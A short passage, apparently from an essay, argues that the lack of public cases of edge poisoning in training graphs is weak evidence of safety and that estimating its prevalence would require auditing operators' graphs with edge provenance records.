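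Even if there were no public cases, that would be weak evidence of safety. For a case to become public, an operator would have to notice the loss of accuracy, trace it to false edges rather than ordinary changes in the data, and decide to publish. A loss of a few percentage points is easy to miss without a clean graph for comparison. But the difficulty of detection isn't evidence that such attacks are happening, and people who want to deceive a deployed system may have simpler ways to do it. To estimate how common edge poisoning is, researchers would need to audit operators' training graphs, with records of who created each edge and when.
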